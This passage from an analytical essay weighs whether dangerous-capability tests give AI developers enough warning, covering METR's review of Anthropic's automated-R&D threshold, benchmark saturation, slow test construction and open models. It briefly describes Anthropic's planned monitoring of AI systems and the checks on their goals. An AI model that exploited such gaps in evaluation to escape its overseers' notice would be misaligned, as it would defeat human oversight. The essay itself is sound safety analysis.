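But the expectation came late compared with the measurements. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the August report implied a speed-up of 1.97, only 1.5% below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced the crossing 118 days after the date of those models.

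The delay may be shorter than that suggests. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold, since it also requires AI to be responsible for much of the speed-up. Anthropic therefore showed foresight in not waiting for an observed doubling, but the observed speed-up was already so close to twofold that this may not have gained much time.

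Outsiders can't check how far ahead Anthropic was looking. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models. As Zinner points out, the company also didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It would have made the same announcement whether it expected a doubling next month or in a year.

Anthropic's policy contains a plan for this stage. The company intends to record all critical AI development work, use AI to look for security threats from both employees and AI systems, and systematically check its models' goals and behaviour. But on 10 November it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and it gave no date for completing the plan.

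### The case that warning is too short

**Tests saturate before they can rule a danger out.** The record supports this argument well. The public hacking exercises saturated this way, and OpenAI's virology test had lost much of its use by the time the company made its first High rating. Stanford's 2026 AI Index describes tests that were meant to stay hard for years but saturated within months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that the abilities needed for AI research are increasingly hard to measure.

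A saturated benchmark no longer provides evidence that a model is safe, but developers can still take precautions. Anthropic did so in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026, while the level of danger was uncertain. Losing that evidence is much more serious under a rule that requires a developer to show that a model is dangerous before taking precautions.

**New tests take months to build.** The host of an Epoch AI podcast raises the case of a benchmark that takes six months to develop and is saturated when it comes out. On a logistic curve with a one-year transition, a benchmark on which models score 20% when work begins would be at 69% six months later. Even if the designers aim for tasks on which models score 5%, the best score at launch would be 32%.

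MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether an AI can rebuild an existing program from its documentation without seeing the code. Tom Adamczewski, who led the engineering, had expected it to be very hard, but he says that models could already do many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. Tests for dangerous abilities can take even longer to develop, because the builders need specialists and have to keep the questions secret.

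**Companies use models before they release them.** OpenAI's warning about Astra concerned a model that the public couldn't use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal use, which suggests that the company takes the period before release seriously. The report also lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

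Safeguards added at release, as with Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, come in time to guard against misuse by the public but not against theft. For AI that speeds up AI research, the danger comes mainly from internal use, so safeguards triggered by release would come too late.

**A rival's safeguards may lag.** The two biological cases give some reason for optimism, since OpenAI and Anthropic took similar precautions eight weeks apart. Open models give reason for concern. V4.1-Flash and K3.1 Pro both solve more than 80% of Moonshot's hacking tasks, and nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. Constantin says safety researchers find that open models have weaker safeguards than closed ones.

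One company's careful preparation can't solve this problem. If a developer holds back a model for six months but a rival releases one with the same ability after two, the public gets only two months of protection, though the developer still avoids adding to the danger itself. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). At the time, Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace.

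### The case that warning is adequate or can be made so

**A score can climb faster than real-world ability.** If so, developers have more time than the calculations imply, because the danger arrives later than the benchmark suggests. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer half of the questions like those in GPQA to change the economy and society much more than it did. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, explains that a high GPQA score shows a model can answer self-contained science questions at graduate level, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it can do science.

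OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on office tasks that come with all the necessary documents. Models were close to saturating it while they still failed badly on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance jobs. Someone who looked only at GDPval would have expected models to replace office workers much sooner than someone who looked at both.

In OpenAI's biological evaluation, the agent beat most experts on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, but the experts who used it thought a beginner would still struggle with lab work. Even with a good text answer, a person still has to grow the cells, handle the equipment and notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

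The argument is much weaker for hacking, where a developer can't count on the extra time that laboratory work provides in biology. An attacker works on a computer, as the model does in the test, and can try again after a failure. Moonshot's benchmark already uses real software flaws, which makes the test closer to a real attack. Some gap remains because real targets have defenders and monitoring that a test may leave out.

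The gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness may not stay the same size. Burnham notes that coding agents have become useful for many tasks that don't closely resemble those in benchmarks. The extra warning time from this gap is only a guess unless someone measures the gap directly, for example by testing whether beginners do better laboratory work with a model's help.

**Harder benchmarks can keep replacing saturated ones.** Burnham points out that GPQA lasted about two years even though its makers wrote it before reasoning models existed. He thinks a usable benchmark exists wherever someone spends half a day trying to get an AI to do a task and fails.

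MirrorCode shows one way to avoid running out of hard tasks. Its setup works with programs of any size, from tools with ten lines of code to projects with tens of millions. When Adamczewski described it, models could reliably handle most of the tasks, but not yet the hardest programs, which had roughly 100,000 lines. If models solve those, the designers can choose larger ones without changing the method.

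Developers can also build tests faster. Burnham recommends releasing a few hard items early to see how models do, before spending months on a full benchmark. Adamczewski guesses that AI tools already double his speed. In the earlier example, cutting the six months to three would lower the best score at launch from 69% to 43%, leaving a useful part of the rise in scores to observe. Adamczewski also expects people to pay more for good benchmarks as knowing what AI can do becomes more important.

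Replacing old benchmarks with harder ones extends the warning time only if the new ones arrive before the old ones stop working. This approach works better for programming than for weapons. Nobody can run the most dangerous biological task as a test, so evaluators have to use harmless substitutes and expert judgment, neither of which gets harder automatically as models improve. In 2025, OpenAI replaced its hacking puzzles with harder ones, which kept that series of tests useful for a time. Thirteen months later, it still couldn't rule out that a model had reached a dangerous level.

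**Developers can act on trends.** The best evidence is Anthropic's decision after Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prepare protections without waiting for a failed test, which meant they were ready for its next major model. OpenAI's decision to add up small gains is another example.

A trend is less helpful when the next step is much larger than usual. K3's 33.3% would have been a good reason to start work on a safeguard, but steady progress would not have suggested 90.5% in the next version unless it came many months later. Anthropic also admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration in its own research, despite having far better data than any outsider. Trends therefore justify preparing early more than waiting until a predicted date.

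Burnham argues that a benchmark is worth having even if models saturate it on the day of its release, because it turns a vague impression of progress into something definite. For example, near-perfect scores on Cybench show that a model can carry out a known set of hacking exercises. If a safeguard is meant for models with at least that ability, the developer needs no further test to justify it.

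The developer can't tell from the same score whether the model has also reached the next level up. A saturated test is therefore enough to start a safeguard but not to show that a stronger one is unnecessary. This suits a precautionary rule like Anthropic's from 2025, but once every new model passes the test, they all trigger the rule, and it no longer distinguishes one release from another. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology, then gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating. The second rating kept the safeguards in place but gave no new warning about how far the model was from Critical.
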